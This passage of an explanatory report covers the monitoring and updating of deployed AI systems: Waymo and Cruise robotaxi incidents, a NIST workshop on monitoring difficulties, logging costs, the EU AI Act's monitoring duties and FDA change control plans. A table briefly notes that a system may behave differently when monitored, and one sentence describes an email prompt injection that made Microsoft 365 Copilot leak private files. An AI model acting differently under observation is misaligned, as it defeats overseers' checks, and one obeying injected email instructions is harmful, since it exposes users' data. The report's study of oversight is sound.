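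Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes about five months of school. At the rate of autumn 2025, Austin alone would have issued nearly 30 citations in that time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for their absence. However, the record does not show which change made the difference. A citation also requires somebody to notice the pass and act on it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a check of every encounter in the cars' own recordings.

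Waymo's cars had similar trouble after a repair for freeway construction zones. The company began updating its cars on 16 June 2026 and resuming freeway rides on 25 June, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026). In November, three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

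### The Cruise collision

A car can also detect a crash but respond to it wrongly. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software detected the impact but misclassified it as a collision with the side of the car, so the taxi followed its usual procedure of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further.

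Unlike the school-bus passes, this event fell under the federal crash-reporting order. But Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

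## Surveys of practice and the rules on monitoring and updates

The company accounts and fleet records come from a few large operators. To learn what other organisations find difficult, researchers have to ask them or read what they publish.

### What practitioners find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The NIST researchers also read 87 papers. Two of them sorted the workshop statements, and then excerpts from the papers, into six categories of monitoring.

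| Category | What monitoring measures | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | True answers are missing |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Mostly unhappy users answer surveys |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A system may behave differently when monitored |
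| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | The rules keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Harm may be too spread out to show in single incidents |

Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how frequent corrections affect the monitoring of drift (distribution shift over time). The forecasting experiments by Han and colleagues showed that such corrections can hide a lasting change. Some participants also asked whether anyone had recorded how well a system worked at release. Without that baseline and an agreed threshold, nobody can decide when a decline requires action. True answers often arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become available.

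Logging is difficult because one request to an agent may pass through a model provider, a search tool and a company database, each with its own records. Messages between machines also take time, so nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant.

Organisations share little about their incidents. Several public databases collect incident reports, but each has its own criteria, and one participant objected that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and their logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share. Some participants did not know where to report bad model behaviour or what to do after detecting an anomaly.

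A workshop study is good evidence that these difficulties exist, and it can uncover problems that researchers have neglected. Human factors, for example, took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the papers. But it cannot show how common a difficulty is, because the participants were not a random sample of organisations that use AI. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some overlap. The number of statements on a topic measures how much people talked about it, which may have little to do with how much damage it causes. NIST made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes. Rao and colleagues do not report how often the two coders agreed.

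### What published monitoring covers

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed academic papers and "grey literature", such as company blogs, technical reports and the documentation of monitoring tools. They searched six databases and found 9,147 items, of which 322 remained after they removed duplicates and checked titles and abstracts. They added 109 more by following references and citations, then kept 136 after a closer reading, of which 100 were academic and 36 grey.

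The aspects most often monitored in these sources included model performance, data drift and anomalous inputs. Privacy, trust and sustainability appeared rarely, and only in academic work. Only one source covered business value and user engagement, and it was also the only one that covered tracking how often operators retrained a model or went back to an old version. The literature therefore has much more on detecting problems than on recording what happens to the corrections.

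Academic and practitioner writing also gave different reasons for monitoring. Declining model performance was a motive in 28% of the grey sources and 13% of the academic ones. Safety violations were a motive in 8% of the grey sources and 17% of the academic ones, partly because many academic papers deal with cars, robots and other physical machines.

Nearly half of the sources described monitoring that needs no true answers, despite the limits of such methods.

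Naveed and colleagues' counts understate research on detecting drift and unusual inputs, because their review excluded papers that only present a new method for either task. It also excluded large language models, so it covers hardly any of the software agents now in use. Most of the sources concern supervised learning, and very few cover monitoring of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Publication counts also differ from the number of working monitors, since a company may publish a guide to a method that few of its customers use.

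### Logging costs and too many alerts

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that companies are deploying agents faster than they are building ways to monitor them. They cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Their main example is a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. They argue that storing and processing logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive.

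A rough calculation suggests that processing is the larger problem. Suppose the bank takes on 10,000 clients a day and the agents produce 80,000 tokens of text for each.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store six months of text | 2 cents per gigabyte per month | About $12 a month |
| Have a language model read everything once | $1 per million tokens | $800 a day |
| Have people review flagged clients | 1% flagged, 15 minutes each | 25 working hours a day |

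Services that index logs for searching charge more than this for storage, and a log that repeats the whole conversation at every step is many times larger. Even so, text is cheap to store, but video takes up far more space. The bank's agents produce 3.2 gigabytes a day. A car with ten cameras, each recording at 5 megabits per second, would produce that much in under nine minutes.

Srikumar and Nguyen use figures from Anthropic to show how much computation automated checks require. Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, at first added 23% to the computation. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flags. OpenAI's staged review of its agents follows the same principle, but an agent's mistakes may be harder to find than forbidden content.

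On alert overload, the article reports that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. This is only indirect evidence about reviewing AI agents, because these staff watch for cyberattacks and burnout has other causes besides alerts. The bank example is more direct, since a reviewer has to judge whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes time and knowledge of banking.

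Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk uses closely and others lightly. They give the example of network engineers, who may log only one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for estimating how often something happens but poorly for reconstructing a single failure, because the relevant record will usually be missing. It can also be hard to judge the risk from the task alone. In another of their examples, an attacker could send an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's private files. An agent that summarises meeting notes may therefore need close monitoring if it can also read confidential files and send messages.

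### The duty to monitor in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation.

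The monitoring duty in Article 72 must be proportionate to the risk, but the article sets no minimum detection rate, sample size or detection delay. A provider that only waits for complaints would clearly break the rule, but it is harder to tell whether checking one decision in 10,000 is enough.

Other articles partly address the problem of scattered logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and inform the provider when necessary. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days.

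These duties apply only to some autonomous systems. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit falls under the high-risk rules, while an ordinary coding agent usually does not. Road vehicles are largely outside these provisions because they have their own approval and reporting rules.

The high-risk duties have also been delayed. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. There is therefore no record yet of how well Article 72 works in practice.

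### Learning after release under the Act

If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its developers to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a bank's system wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. The bank never finds out that they would have repaid their loans, so the next round of training contains few examples to correct the mistake, and more data of the same kind would not help. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants the system would reject and train the system on whether they repay, though any of these loans may go unpaid.

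Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The description has to cover the change's effect on performance and the measures that will keep the system compliant.

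For most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes before release.

### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans before a medical device goes on sale. A 2022 law allows it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts that a plan for AI software should contain, and the current version (2025) keeps them. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it.

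The three parts are a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In an invented example, a hospital monitor warns nurses when a patient's condition is about to worsen. It has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain once a year on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, with the same inputs and purpose |
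| Protocol: data | Collect data from 20 hospitals and use five of them only for testing |
| Protocol: retraining | Change the weights but keep the network's design |
| Protocol: evaluation | Release only if false alarms have fallen and the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is at least 88%, both overall and for children |
| Protocol: update | Start with two hospitals, inform users, revise the label and restore the old version if detection gets worse |
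| Impact assessment | Nurses might miss a patient in danger, so the simple alarms for pulse and oxygen stay on |

After a year the manufacturer tests a retrained version. It raises fewer false alarms and detects 905 of 1,000 cases, which gives a lower bound of about 89% on the detection rate. Among children it detects 45 of 50, which is almost the same rate, but with so few cases the lower bound is only 80%, so the update fails.

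The manufacturer may keep the old version in use while it collects more data from children. If it releases the update anyway, it departs from the plan, and the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the devices. A version that also predicts a different illness would probably need a new application, because planned changes must stay within the device's intended use.

The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs changes without a human decision, or adapts each device to the hospital that uses it. It advises manufacturers to set limits on automatic changes. Local adaptation makes testing harder because each hospital could end up with a different version.

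### Whether to approve updates in advance

The main argument for approving updates in advance is speed. If a retrained hospital monitor would catch 20 more patients a month, a four-month review means 80 missed warnings. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe a similar benefit for manufacturers, who can make covered changes without filing a new application for each one.

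But if the retrained version has a hidden fault that makes it miss 20 more patients a month, the same review could prevent 80 missed warnings, provided the reviewers find the fault. Under an authorised plan, the FDA has examined the test procedure but not the retrained model. Waymo's school-bus problem shows that fast updates can cause faults as well as fix them, since one software release introduced the problem and another corrected it.

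A plan can also allow slow decline. If each update may lower the detection rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could reduce the rate from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised would limit the total loss to one point. US law has a related safeguard for new devices cleared by comparison with an existing one. The comparison must use the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

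Repeated testing is another weakness. If each inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, a manufacturer that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each.

Advance approval is least useful for errors that nobody foresaw, although finding these is a main reason to monitor systems in use. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and Article 43 covers only changes determined at the first assessment. Retraining on data from more hospitals fits such a plan, but a repair for a new kind of failure may not. The manufacturer may then have to restrict the device's use or restore an older version while it waits for approval.
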